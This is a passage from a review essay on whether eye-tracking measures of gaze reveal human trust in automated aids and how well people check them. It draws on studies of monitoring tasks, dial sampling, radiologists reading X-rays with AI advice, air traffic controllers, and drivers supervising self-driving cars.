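Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, reduced the uncertainty by pooling three experiments in which an automated aid helped people monitor a system. They separated three dimensions of trust. Performance-based trust concerns what the aid does, such as how often it is right. Process-based trust concerns how it works and whether its method suits the task, and purpose-based trust concerns why its designers built it. People with higher performance-based trust looked at the monitoring task less often. They found no such relation for the other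 two dimensions.

This pattern makes sense because someone deciding whether to look at a gauge needs to know how likely the aid is to be wrong, and the good intentions of its designers hardly matter. But the pattern narrows the original claim considerably. A questionnaire that combines the three dimensions into one trust score may show no relation with gaze even when one dimension is related to it, which could explain some of the disagreement between studies.

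*Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) reports the same pattern over time in an experiment with 75 people. Participants completed three sessions of a tracking task and a monitoring task, with a signaling system that was 70% reliable to help with the monitoring. The researchers described the system to some participants as automation and to others as autonomy, but the label made no difference. Over the sessions, performance-based trust rose and participants looked at the monitoring task less. The other two dimensions of trust did not rise.

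The researchers suggest that repeated exposure can help people calibrate their trust, or match it to what the system can do. But people may instead have become complacent about a system that was wrong 30% of the time, or they may have needed fewer looks to read the same gauges after three sessions of practice. Two measures will also almost always correlate if one rises and the other falls over three sessions, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

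Where people look doesn't always depend on how reliable a display is. In a simulated control task, 96 participants supervised three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. They divided their attention about equally among the three, and their ability to detect failures hardly varied with reliability. If people trust a display according to its record and look less at what they trust, they should have looked most at the least reliable one. They may have formed one level of trust for the whole system, in which case their gaze can't show which part of it they should worry about.

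In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the order of people's eye movements. They reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment by Sato's group and found that people with higher performance-based trust scanned more randomly, as measured by entropy. Again, they found no such relation for process-based or purpose-based trust.

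It is not clear how this fits with people looking less at the monitoring task when they trust the automation more. Suppose a student in the kind of flight simulation that Cui and colleagues analyzed spends 80% of her looking time on the tracking task, 15% on the gauges and 5% on the radio. Her stationary entropy is 0.88 bits. If growing trust leads her to shift ten percentage points from the gauges to the tracking task, her gaze becomes more concentrated and the entropy falls to 0.57 bits. For the entropy to rise while she looks at the gauges less, her gaze has to spread out elsewhere. For example, it would rise to 1.05 bits if she spent 75% of the time on the tracking task, 10% on the gauges and 15% on the radio.

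The two results can both hold only if trust frees people to spread their attention over the remaining tasks. Workload alone might also explain the entropy result. Cui and colleagues found that students scanned less predictably when tracking was easy, and people may think better of an aid when a session is going well. All of this evidence on the three dimensions of trust comes from overlapping groups of researchers using similar monitoring tasks, so the papers are not fully independent of one another.

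### How the choice of area can reverse the result

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* gives the usual rule that people trust automation less if they look more often at the area containing its process, task or outcomes. On a radiologist's screen, however, the task area is the X-ray, which is the raw data, and the outcome is the AI system's recommendation. There is no reason to expect trust to have the same effect on how often the radiologist looks at each, and the effects may well be opposite.

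Consider two imaginary radiologists. The first distrusts the AI system and spends most of her time on the X-ray. The second trusts it and spends most of his time on the AI panel, reading its description of the nodule and its advice on what to do next. The result depends on which area the researcher outlines:

| Area of interest | Distrustful reader | Trusting reader | Apparent effect of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
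| X-ray | 65% | 25% | Less looking |
| AI panel | 25% | 65% | More looking |
| Both together | 90% | 90% | None |

This problem isn't peculiar to these numbers. Let *T* be a person's trust and let $s_R$, $s_A$ and $s_O$ be their dwell shares for the raw data, the aid and everything else. The shares always add up to 100%, and a constant can't vary with trust, so the covariances (which have the same signs as the correlations) must cancel:

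$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,s_R)+\mathrm{Cov}(T,s_A)+\mathrm{Cov}(T,s_O)=0$$

If higher trust goes with a smaller share of looking time on one area, it must go with a larger share elsewhere. In the driving studies, the larger share usually went to the secondary task, but it can go to the aid itself when the aid has a lot to look at. Two teams could therefore correctly calculate opposite effects of trust from the same recordings by measuring different areas.

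In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, Cai, Demir and colleagues tested 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions but requires the driver to take over when asked. Participants used an in-vehicle display and experienced automated driving, manual driving and the transitions between them. The researchers measured the number and length of fixations and the time to first fixation, and found that higher trust significantly influenced attention.

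The meaning of such an influence depends on the area and the moment. A look at the road can be a check on the car during automated driving, because the road is the raw data, but during manual driving it is just part of driving. A look at the display may mean that the driver doubts the car and wants to know what it has detected, or that the driver trusts the display to signal any problem and has stopped watching the road for it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cautions that glances at an area count only when trust in the automation is relevant at that moment.

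The monitoring experiments have a milder version of the problem. In the simulation that Cui and colleagues analyzed, the aid's lights and the gauges shared one area, so a student who relied completely on the aid and watched only its lights could have the same dwell share as one who verified it by checking each light against its gauge.

### Estimating trust by machine learning

Some researchers hope to overcome the weakness of single measures by combining many. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) describes work towards a program that estimates a person's trust from eye-tracker data while they work. In the usual approach, researchers record gaze and collect trust ratings from the same people, and the program learns which combinations of gaze scores go with which ratings. It can then estimate trust for someone who hasn't filled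 in a questionnaire.

This approach can use patterns that a simple correlation would miss, such as long fixations that signal doubt only when they fall on the raw data. But the program learns to predict questionnaire answers, so any errors in those answers carry over to its predictions. If a participant rates their trust once every ten minutes, the program has to treat ten minutes of changing behavior as a single level of trust. A program trained on one screen layout may also have learned where the gauges were rather than anything general about trust. A fair test would use new people, and ideally a new display.

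*Eye-Tracking Characteristics* has the more ambitious goal of determining from eye movements whether a person's trust is too high, too low or about right. Gaze alone can't show this, because the right level of trust depends on how good the aid is. A person who rarely looks at the raw data may be trusting appropriately if the aid is excellent, but recklessly if it is poor.

### Gaze as a measure of checking without trust

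Defenders of eye tracking can reasonably reply to the mixed evidence that gaze can measure checking even if it fails to measure trust, because trust is an attitude and checking is a behavior. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* itself describes gaze measures as an expression of monitoring or verification behavior. A radiologist may trust her AI system completely and still examine every X-ray because her hospital requires it. Another may distrust the same system and skip the X-rays because forty patients are waiting. An eye tracker that recorded more looking by the first radiologist would correctly show that she checked more, but a researcher who used it to infer trust would be wrong about both.

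Most cross-checks should come from people who trust an aid only partly, because they think it is worth consulting but might be wrong. People who trust it completely have no reason to look at the raw data, and people who distrust it completely have no reason to look at the recommendation. For example, a radiologist who thinks an AI system is useless will study the X-ray at length and ignore the AI panel, so her dwell share for the raw data will be high but her cross-check count will be close to zero. If cross-checks do peak at partial trust, a study will find that they increase with trust, decrease with it or show no relation to it, depending on how trusting its participants are.

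Accepting this reply means giving up much of the appeal of gaze in self-driving cars, which was that it might reveal a driver's trust without a questionnaire. It also means that some of the best-known evidence supports a claim about trust rather than checking. The driving experiments validated gaze against self-reported trust, and agreement with a trust questionnaire doesn't establish that drivers who looked at the road were checking the automation. To test gaze as a measure of checking, researchers need to build mistakes into the aid and compare the eye movements of people who catch them with those of people who don't.

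## The view that looking must be judged against how much checking is needed

Moray and Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because even an observer who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. People can read only one gauge at a time, and a fault may come and go on another gauge in the meantime. So when an experimenter builds a mistake into an aid, the people who miss it may have looked at the raw data as often as they should have, even if they looked less than the people who caught it.

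For example, an operator may have so many gauges that the best schedule allows one look at the pressure gauge every five seconds. If a fault sends the needle into the red for two seconds, a perfect operator will miss it 60% of the time. A careless operator who looks every twenty seconds will miss it 90% of the time. An investigator who starts out thinking that the operator is equally likely to be perfect or careless should therefore raise the probability of "careless" only from 50% to 60% after one missed fault.

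Moray and Inagaki concluded that a person is complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would in the same job. If they look often enough and still miss a fault, the job may have too many gauges or the warning may be too brief. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Merritt and colleagues find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from errors, because that makes the supposed result of complacency part of its definition.

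### How often a dial needs a look

To use this standard, a researcher must know how often an optimal observer would look. In the 1960s, John Senders worked this out for dials with moving pointers, using a theorem from communications engineering. The theorem depends on a signal's bandwidth, *W*, which is the highest frequency it contains, in cycles per second (Hz).

Suppose a pointer swings back and forth *W* times a second and someone looks at it every *T* seconds. On look number *n*, its position is $\cos(2\pi WnT)$. A pointer swinging $1/T - W$ times a second would be in the same place on every look:

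$$\cos\left(2\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{T}-W\right)nT\right)=\cos(2\pi n-2\pi WnT)=\cos(2\pi WnT)$$

Someone who looks at a 0.3 Hz dial 0.4 times a second therefore gets the same readings as from a 0.1 Hz dial, and could think the pointer is moving at a third of its real speed. They can rule out the slower pointer only by looking more often. To be sure that no other frequency within the dial's range fits the readings, they need $1/T - W$ to be above *W*, which gives

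$$\frac{1}{T} > 2W$$

Senders's standard is therefore 2*W* looks per second. A dial at 0.3 Hz needs 0.6 looks per second, or one every 1.7 seconds.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Their looks per second rose with bandwidth at a rate of 2.44*W*, fairly close to the predicted 2*W*. But when five other students watched six dials, the rate was only 0.61*W*.

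### What 86 people did with six dials

Eisma and colleagues repeated Senders's six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that recorded 2,000 times a second. Senders had filmed his participants' eyes at 12 frames a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line. They practiced for 20 seconds on one dial, whereas Senders's students had trained for at least ten hours.

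The results were still nearly the same. In both experiments, the students looked at a dial about 0.2 + 0.6*W* times a second. This is how that compares with Senders's standard:

| Bandwidth of dial (Hz) | Looks per second needed (2*W*) | Looks per second made (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
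| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| All six | 2.40 | 1.92 |

By this standard, the students looked too little at the three fastest dials and too much at the three slowest. They also responded within half a second to only about half of the crossings. Complacency about automation can't explain this, because they had no aid to rely on and no other task to do. The pointers on the six dials made roughly one crossing a second in total, which was more than most people could keep up with.

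Senders had no record of where the pointers were when his students looked at them, so he couldn't tell whether they looked on a regular schedule. Eisma and colleagues recorded both the pointer positions and where students looked, and found that students didn't follow a regular schedule. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, regardless of direction. When the pointer on a low-bandwidth dial moved quickly, students looked at it about as much as at the high-bandwidth dials. The researchers think students noticed the movement in their peripheral vision, which other researchers can test by blocking peripheral vision.

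2*W* is a doubtful standard even for dials, because it is the rate someone needs to reconstruct a pointer's whole path, and the students only had to catch crossings. An observer who sees a slow pointer far from the line can reasonably ignore it for several seconds. Under an extended version of the theorem, people who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position need only *W* looks per second. Looking at the 0.3 Hz dial 0.45 times a second is therefore too little by the original version but more than enough by the extended one.

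### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

The arrangement of the dials also affected where people looked. Looks per second rose with bandwidth at a rate of 1.00*W* when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but only 0.44*W* when they were towards the outer edges, although the dials needed just as much watching in both arrangements.

Eisma and colleagues interpret their results using a model that Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2003. In this model, four things determine how likely someone is to look at an area. *Salience* is how much the area stands out from its surroundings, and *effort* is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. *Expectancy* is how often the person expects something to change there, and *value* is how much it matters to notice the change. A common version is a weighted sum,

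$$A = w_S S - w_F F + w_X X + w_V V$$

where *A* is the area's pull on attention, *S* is salience, *F* effort, *X* expectancy and *V* value, and each *w* is a weight. Effort has a minus sign because people avoid long eye movements.

The model describes where people look, which may differ from where they should look. An optimal observer would rely mainly on expectancy and value, and would consider effort only because it takes time. Suppose a radiologist's AI system puts a bright red box around one spot, while an older X-ray that would settle the question is on a second monitor. The box's salience draws her eye, and the effort of looking at the second monitor discourages her from checking the older X-ray, even if it is more useful. If she skips it, moving it next to the new one may help more than telling her to be vigilant.

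The four influences are hard to separate. A fast pointer is more salient, changes more often and may seem more important. Fitts and colleagues took pilots' frequent looks at an instrument as a sign that it was important. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked at some instruments more often because the pointers moved faster. Fitts's team hadn't recorded the pointers' movements, so nobody could check this. The Delft experiment doesn't settle the question either, because all six dials were equally important.

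### When a check is worth its cost

A written recommendation doesn't change, so it has no bandwidth, and Senders's standard can't be used to decide how often the radiologist should check one. She needs a standard that includes how serious a mistake would be. Carbonell proposed one for cockpit instruments in 1966. In his model, looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, so the pilot should look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Risk combines the probability that the instrument has passed its limit since the last look with how serious it would be to miss that.

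A simple version for advice needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the mistake, *L* the loss from following wrong advice and *c* the cost of checking. Accepting without checking has an expected loss of *pL*. Checking has an expected loss of $p(1-d)L + c$, because some mistakes get through and the check itself takes time. Checking is better when

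$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose *d* is 0.8, *L* is 100 and *c* is 1, with *L* and *c* in the same unit. If the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a check prevents an average loss of 1.6, which is more than *c*, so checking is worthwhile. If the aid is wrong in 1% of cases, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.8, so checking isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is an error rate of 1.25%. If an update raises a system's accuracy from 98% to 99%, a radiologist who then stops checking would look complacent in an eye-tracking study, but by this rule she is right to stop.

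Weather forecasters use a similar rule to decide when to issue a warning. Roulston and Smith apply it to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. Calling out six villagers for an hour costs $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total, so the boy should raise the alarm even if he thinks the chance of a wolf is only 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. In the same way, a radiologist who is right to check an aid that errs in 2% of cases will find nothing wrong in 98 checks out of 100, so checking will seem to her like a waste of time.

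The simple rule leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the aid is right, checking leads the radiologist to wrongly reject its advice, also at a loss of 100. With *p* at 0.02, this adds 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 to the expected loss from each check. The total is now 1.98, more than the expected loss of 1.6 that the check prevents.

The rule also treats all cases alike. Suppose an aid is wrong in 1% of cases overall, 7% of the hardest tenth and 0.33% of the rest. A check saves 5.6 on a hard case and about 0.27 on an easy one, so she should check the hard cases and skip the others. Her average dwell share for the X-ray would then be low for good reason. To judge her, a researcher would have to score her gaze separately for hard and easy cases, as Eisma and colleagues had to know where each pointer was.

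Whether Skitka's flight-simulation students checked enough is less clear under this rule than their errors suggest. They believed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong and knew that the gauges were always right, so *d* was close to 1. Given those beliefs, a check was worthwhile if a mistake did at least 5.6 times as much harm as a look. At the true error rate of 6%, it had to do about 17 times as much. Looking at the gauges took time from the joystick task, and the error counts don't measure the harm this did.

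People can also fail to check for different reasons. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to drop the label "complacency" and ask instead whether the person perceived the risk and whether they were willing to tolerate it. For example, a radiologist who thinks an aid is wrong in 0.1% of cases when the true figure is 2% needs better information. If she knows the true figure and accepts the risk because patients are waiting, better information won't change what she does.

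### Swedish controllers and the cost of examining alerts

In a busy job, the main drawback of a check is that it takes time the person could have spent on something else. Lundberg and colleagues began their field studies of air traffic controllers after aircraft in Swedish airspace came too close together in 2011 and 2012, even though the conflict detection tool was working as designed.

Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015), in *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, examined recordings of 12 controllers with 9 to 38 years of experience, from simulator sessions that tested their competence. One display plotted predicted conflicts by distance and time remaining. Another drew an aircraft's planned route on the radar screen and colored the stretches where a conflict was likely. In sessions where controllers had both displays, they fixated on the route display 115 times on average, or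 2.7% of the total.

That is a small share, but single alerts could take up a lot of attention. One controller needed five seconds and 14 fixations to examine a conflict, and another spent 16 seconds and 53 fixations on two alerts, one more urgent than the other. Some alerts were also false. For example, the tool could predict a conflict between two aircraft at the same height because it didn't account for one flying more slowly. The controller had to examine the alert to discover that it was false, and couldn't use those fixations to search for conflicts the tool had missed.

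Lundberg and colleagues say only that there "may (at times)" be a trade-off between the two, and they didn't test whether controllers who examined more alerts missed more conflicts. The tool also found conflicts that controllers couldn't have found by searching the radar. One controller used it to examine a conflict nearly four minutes before the two aircraft appeared on the radar screen.

The recordings also show why a delay in looking must be judged against the time available. One controller kept scanning the traffic for 48 seconds after an alert appeared before looking at the tool. The predicted conflict was about 15 minutes away, so the delay need not mean neglect. When an alert concerned a conflict less than five minutes away, the same controller looked at the tool several times within 16 seconds. Like the students with the dials, she seems to have looked more when the situation was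 more urgent. Lundberg and colleagues warn that a long delay could be dangerous if a conflict were only minutes away.

### Setting a standard outside the laboratory

The main objection to this view is that its standard usually can't be calculated. Eisma and colleagues knew every dial's bandwidth because they had programmed it. A hospital rarely knows how often its AI system is wrong for a particular kind of patient, and that rate can change with a new scanner or a software update. The loss from a mistake can range from an unnecessary scan to a death. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.03 and *L* from 30 to 300, with *d* still at 0.8, a check reduces the expected loss by between 0.12 and 7.2. The cost of a check, 1, falls inside that range, so the rule can't be used to decide whether to check.

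The value of a look is just as uncertain. The cases that mislead an AI system may also be hard for people, so *d* may be lowest when the aid is wrong. But the radiologist also learns something from each check about how reliable the aid is. If she never checks, she won't notice when it gets worse, so an occasional check can be worthwhile even if it fails the rule. People may also disagree about whose losses count, since a check takes the radiologist's time, while the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake.

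Researchers can get around part of this by recording the same readers on similar cases with and without the aid, and measuring how much less they look at the raw data when the aid is present. This shows a change in checking, but not whether the change is a mistake. Radiologists who search less of an image when they have AI marks may be responding sensibly, since an aid that saves no effort has little point. The comparison is more informative if researchers also record whether readers miss more of the problems that the aid doesn't report.

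Another standard can come from people who reliably catch the aid's mistakes. A researcher could record their gaze and see how far other people's gaze falls short of it. Job title alone isn't enough to identify them, because experts become complacent too. Copying experts' short dwells could also make a trainee worse at checking.

In an experiment, researchers can set the costs, for example by paying participants for correct decisions and charging them for time spent on the raw data. They then know *L* and *c* and can choose *p*, though they still have to measure *d*. Participants who risk a few dollars may not behave like clinicians treating patients, but researchers can work out how much participants should check and see whether they check less.

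Even without exact values, a researcher can test whether looking changes in the right direction. By the cost rule, people should check more when an aid is less reliable or a mistake is more serious. The 96 people who watched three displays about equally, although the displays differed in reliability, seem to fail this test. But the best amount of looking doesn't always depend on reliability. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the cost of different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, and found that the best strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over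 time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

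## The view that looking is not the same as taking in

Senders's sampling rate and the cost rule both concern how often a person should look, and both assume that a look delivers the information. If it often doesn't, a radiologist could look at the X-rays as often as an optimal observer would and still accept every wrong recommendation. People also pick up information from places they never look at directly. Researchers using gaze recordings can therefore count a look as a check when the person took nothing in, or miss a check made without a direct look. The eye-mind assumption allows for such cases, but only if they are rare.

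### Opening all the evidence and following wrong advice

The button presses in Skitka's study couldn't show whether students had skipped the gauges or had read and discounted them. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tried to separate these explanations and found evidence for a third, that people can carry out checks without taking in the information.

In their experiment, 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, such as a valve, an alarm came on and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. If the student accepted it, the aid carried out the repair. The raw data (tank levels, flow rates and history graphs) stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and each click revealed one item for ten seconds. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared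 about twice a minute.

The students knew how to check the aid because they had practiced diagnosing faults without it and passed a test on doing so. The researchers had also warned them that the aid could fail and told them to always cross-check it. At the end of the session, after at least five correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. The simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected that diagnosis. The researchers then asked the student which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown.

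Of the 88 students, 77 rejected the wrong diagnosis and 11 followed it. Six of those 11 hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low, and one couldn't recall how two readings related to each other. Only one of the 11 knew the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following it. Among the 77 who caught the mistake, only four failed the same recall questions.

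Four out of five is a high share, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The recall questions are also an imperfect test of awareness. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three students may have worked out their answer from the diagnosis instead of remembering the reading.

A bigger problem with applying the result to eye tracking is that the study logged mouse clicks, not gaze. A student may have opened the nitrogen flow and then looked at the carbon dioxide level for the ten seconds that the nitrogen flow was on the screen. The researchers call the error "looking-but-not-seeing", but confirming that students looked would require an eye tracker.

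*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment as the second of its two, so the two papers don't provide independent support for this result. Its first experiment tested 56 different students, some of whom worked without an aid. Eighteen students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the evidence against it.

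The researchers also measured how long students spent on each reading. Students who caught the mistake spent much longer than usual on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who opened contradictory readings but missed the mistake spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. Someone who noticed the conflict and then decided to trust the aid would probably have paused over it, so Manzey and colleagues think these students had stopped paying attention to what they opened.

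Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had opened all the raw data they needed to check it. A score that counts which raw data a person opened would give all 16 full marks. Comparing how long a person spends on the raw data when the aid is wrong and when it is right should be more informative, but researchers can do this only once they know which recommendations were wrong.

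### Missed nodules that radiologists had looked at

Research on radiologists provides evidence from gaze itself. In the 1970s, Kundel and Nodine recorded radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and then sorted the nodules they missed by how long they had looked near each one. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe the scheme:

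| Type of error | What the recording shows | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | No fixation within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition | Gaze within 2.8 degrees for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision | Gaze within 2.8 degrees for more than 600 milliseconds | About 45% |

The idea is that a radiologist whose eyes only pass briefly over a nodule has failed to pick it out from the background, while one who looks longer has picked it out but wrongly dismissed it. On these figures, radiologists had looked at or near roughly 70% of the nodules they missed.

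The 600-millisecond threshold is a convention, since no known mental event at that moment turns one kind of error into another. A reader may spend a full second near a nodule because she is studying the rib that crosses it. According to Brunyé and colleagues, a follow-up study found that fixations longer than 300 milliseconds improved decisions but not recognition, which would suggest a different cutoff.

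Average looking times for missed nodules also vary widely. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules. In one, readers spent an average of 3.10 seconds on the missed nodules that they had fixated. The review also reports an average of 0.31 seconds for misses by readers who expected to find many nodules. With a 600-millisecond threshold, a miss with the 3.10-second average is a decision error, and one with the 0.31-second average is a recognition error.

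How close a reader's gaze comes to a nodule matters as much as how long it stays there. The studies in the review counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze came within a set distance, which ranged from one to three degrees. Since the fovea covers only about one degree on either side of the point of fixation, a reader can look 2.8 degrees away from a nodule without seeing it sharply.

To see how much this matters, imagine a viewer who recognizes nothing and moves their eyes at random over an X-ray that measures 20 by 20 degrees, or about 21 centimeters square at a distance of 60 centimeters. If *r* is the radius around the nodule in degrees, and edge effects are ignored, the chance that at least one of *n* fixations lands inside it is

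$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{\pi r^2}{400}\right)^n$$

With 30 fixations, which take about ten seconds, the chance is 85% for a radius of 2.8 degrees but only 21% for a radius of one degree. If each fixation lasts 250 milliseconds, it takes three of them to exceed 600 milliseconds. This viewer's misses would then fall into the three classes as follows:

| Radius | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
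|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 79% | 21% | Less than 1% |
| 2.8 degrees | 15% | 57% | 28% |

With the wider radius, 28% of the misses in this example count as wrong decisions, even though the viewer made no decisions. Random scanning is a plausible comparison, because Van De Luecht and Reed report that a computer program that scanned X-rays at random covered about as much of the image in the first ten seconds as human readers did. Real radiologists do seem to linger near nodules they miss, since their figure of 45% is well above 28%. But in some of the misses where they apparently looked at the nodule, their gaze probably only passed near it.

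These error classes matter more when an AI system marks a suspicious spot. The mark shows the reader where to look, so few of her mistakes about that spot will be search errors. She may still look at the spot and misjudge it, and a record of where she looked is little help in detecting that.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

People can miss large, obvious things when they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested this with 24 radiologists, who searched five sets of CT images for lung nodules while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in a few images in the last set. Only four of the radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices who did the same task did. Most of the 20 radiologists who missed it had looked directly at its location.

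This study recorded gaze, which the Berlin click logs did not. Its weakness is that the radiologists were not looking for a gorilla. They were searching for small, pale, round spots and may have been right to ignore a large dark shape, whereas a radiologist who checks an AI's mark knows what the mark is supposed to show.

In a more realistic version of the problem, a patient who comes in with suspected pneumonia may turn out to have a lung nodule. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists are usually expected to report such incidental findings and may have specific search strategies for them. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on radiology, some of which tested clinically relevant unexpected findings, such as a large breast mass. An AI recommendation could narrow attention in the same way. If it reads "probable nodule, right upper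 lobe", a radiologist may examine that spot carefully and miss a fracture beside it.

It is also hard to prove that someone saw nothing. In an experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared unexpectedly at the edge of their view, and 28.6% of them said afterwards that they hadn't noticed anything unusual. Yet as a group, these people identified where the line had been more often than expected by chance. Some of them had evidently taken in something but perhaps weren't confident enough to say yes. Any count of people who "didn't see" something is therefore doubtful if it comes from a single yes-or-no question. This is less of a problem for the Berlin study, where three students reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was low.

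### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Someone can also see a problem clearly and not act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers on a track in a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead. The drivers had to supervise it and step in when necessary. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved to reveal either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. For 76 drivers, the test car was set up not to brake or steer around the obstacle, and 21 of them (28%) crashed into it while looking at it.

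All 76 drivers had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders to watch the road if they looked away too much. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but didn't prevent the crashes.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reanalyzed the recordings of these 76 drivers. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the car ahead, and was in full view again for roughly the last three seconds. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer.

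The drivers who crashed seem to have seen the obstacle, and 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it. They may have been making excuses, but drivers who reported low trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle put their hands on the wheel and steered earlier, and none of them crashed. Drivers also gave those trust ratings after the event, so the crash itself may have influenced the ratings.

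The gaze measure was also less precise than "eyes on the obstacle" implies. People watched videos of the drivers' faces and counted any look through the windshield in the direction of travel as a look at the road, even if the driver was staring at the back of the car ahead or at nothing in particular. The obstacle was straight ahead and there was no other traffic, so most drivers probably did look at it, but the recordings can't show exactly when.

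Gaze in the final seconds hardly distinguished the drivers who crashed from those who didn't, because a sudden obstacle attracts everyone's eyes. How drivers had watched the road before the obstacle appeared was a better indicator of whether they were ready to act. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding 30 minutes.

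The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar gap between looking and acting. Level 2 cars steer and control their speed, but the driver must supervise them constantly. Drivers of the automated car first looked at hazards at about the same time as manual drivers but braked or steered significantly later.

A radiologist could do the same. She looks at the pale spot, thinks it is probably a rib, and accepts the AI's diagnosis of a nodule because she assumes the system has detected something she can't see. She has compared the recommendation with the raw data, so by definition she has verified it. Looking longer wouldn't help her, but knowing what the system can and can't detect might.

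### Taking in what the eyes never land on

Conversely, people can use information they don't fixate. One reason is covert attention, attending to a place without moving the eyes there. A driver can keep her eyes on the car ahead while attending to a cyclist at the edge of her view. Covert attention also helps explain why people look without seeing, because someone whose eyes rest on an X-ray may be attending to the clock beside it.

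How much a person can take in without looking directly at it depends on peripheral vision, which is good at detecting movement. In 1955, Senders and colleagues asked people to look straight ahead and read dials placed off to one side. They could distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart almost perfectly, even when the dial was 40 degrees from where they were looking. On a panel 60 centimeters away, that is half a meter to the side.

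The Delft researchers who repeated Senders's six-dial experiment suspected that students had used peripheral vision to spot fast-moving pointers. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested this with 33 students. In half of the trials, an eye tracker controlled the display so that students could see only a circle around the point they were looking at, and the rest of the screen was gray. The circle was 8.3 degrees across and each dial was 5.3 degrees, so students could see one dial at a time.

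Students caught 46.8% of the pointer crossings with a full view and 31.1% with the circle. The circle also made them much worse at deciding where to look. With a full view, the fitted slope was 0.47 looks per second for each hertz of bandwidth, which works out to about 0.21 more looks per second at the fastest dial than at the slowest. With the circle, the slope fell to 0.095 and the difference to about 0.04. Fast-moving pointers no longer attracted the students' eyes, and students stayed longer on each dial.

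Peripheral vision can help students in two ways. A student might notice a pointer moving quickly in the corner of her eye and then look at it, and the tracker would record the check. Or she might see the pointer cross the line and press the key without ever looking at that dial, and the tracker would miss the check. The overall detection rates combine the two. Counting the correct key presses for dials that students weren't looking at would help separate them, as long as the researcher allowed for students who had looked at the dial a moment earlier and anticipated the crossing.

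The task also made peripheral vision unusually useful, because the pointers moved constantly and the dials were large. The students had little practice with any one arrangement of dials, so they had few expectations to guide them when they couldn't see the rest of the screen. Eisma and colleagues suggest that people with many hours of practice would depend less on peripheral vision.

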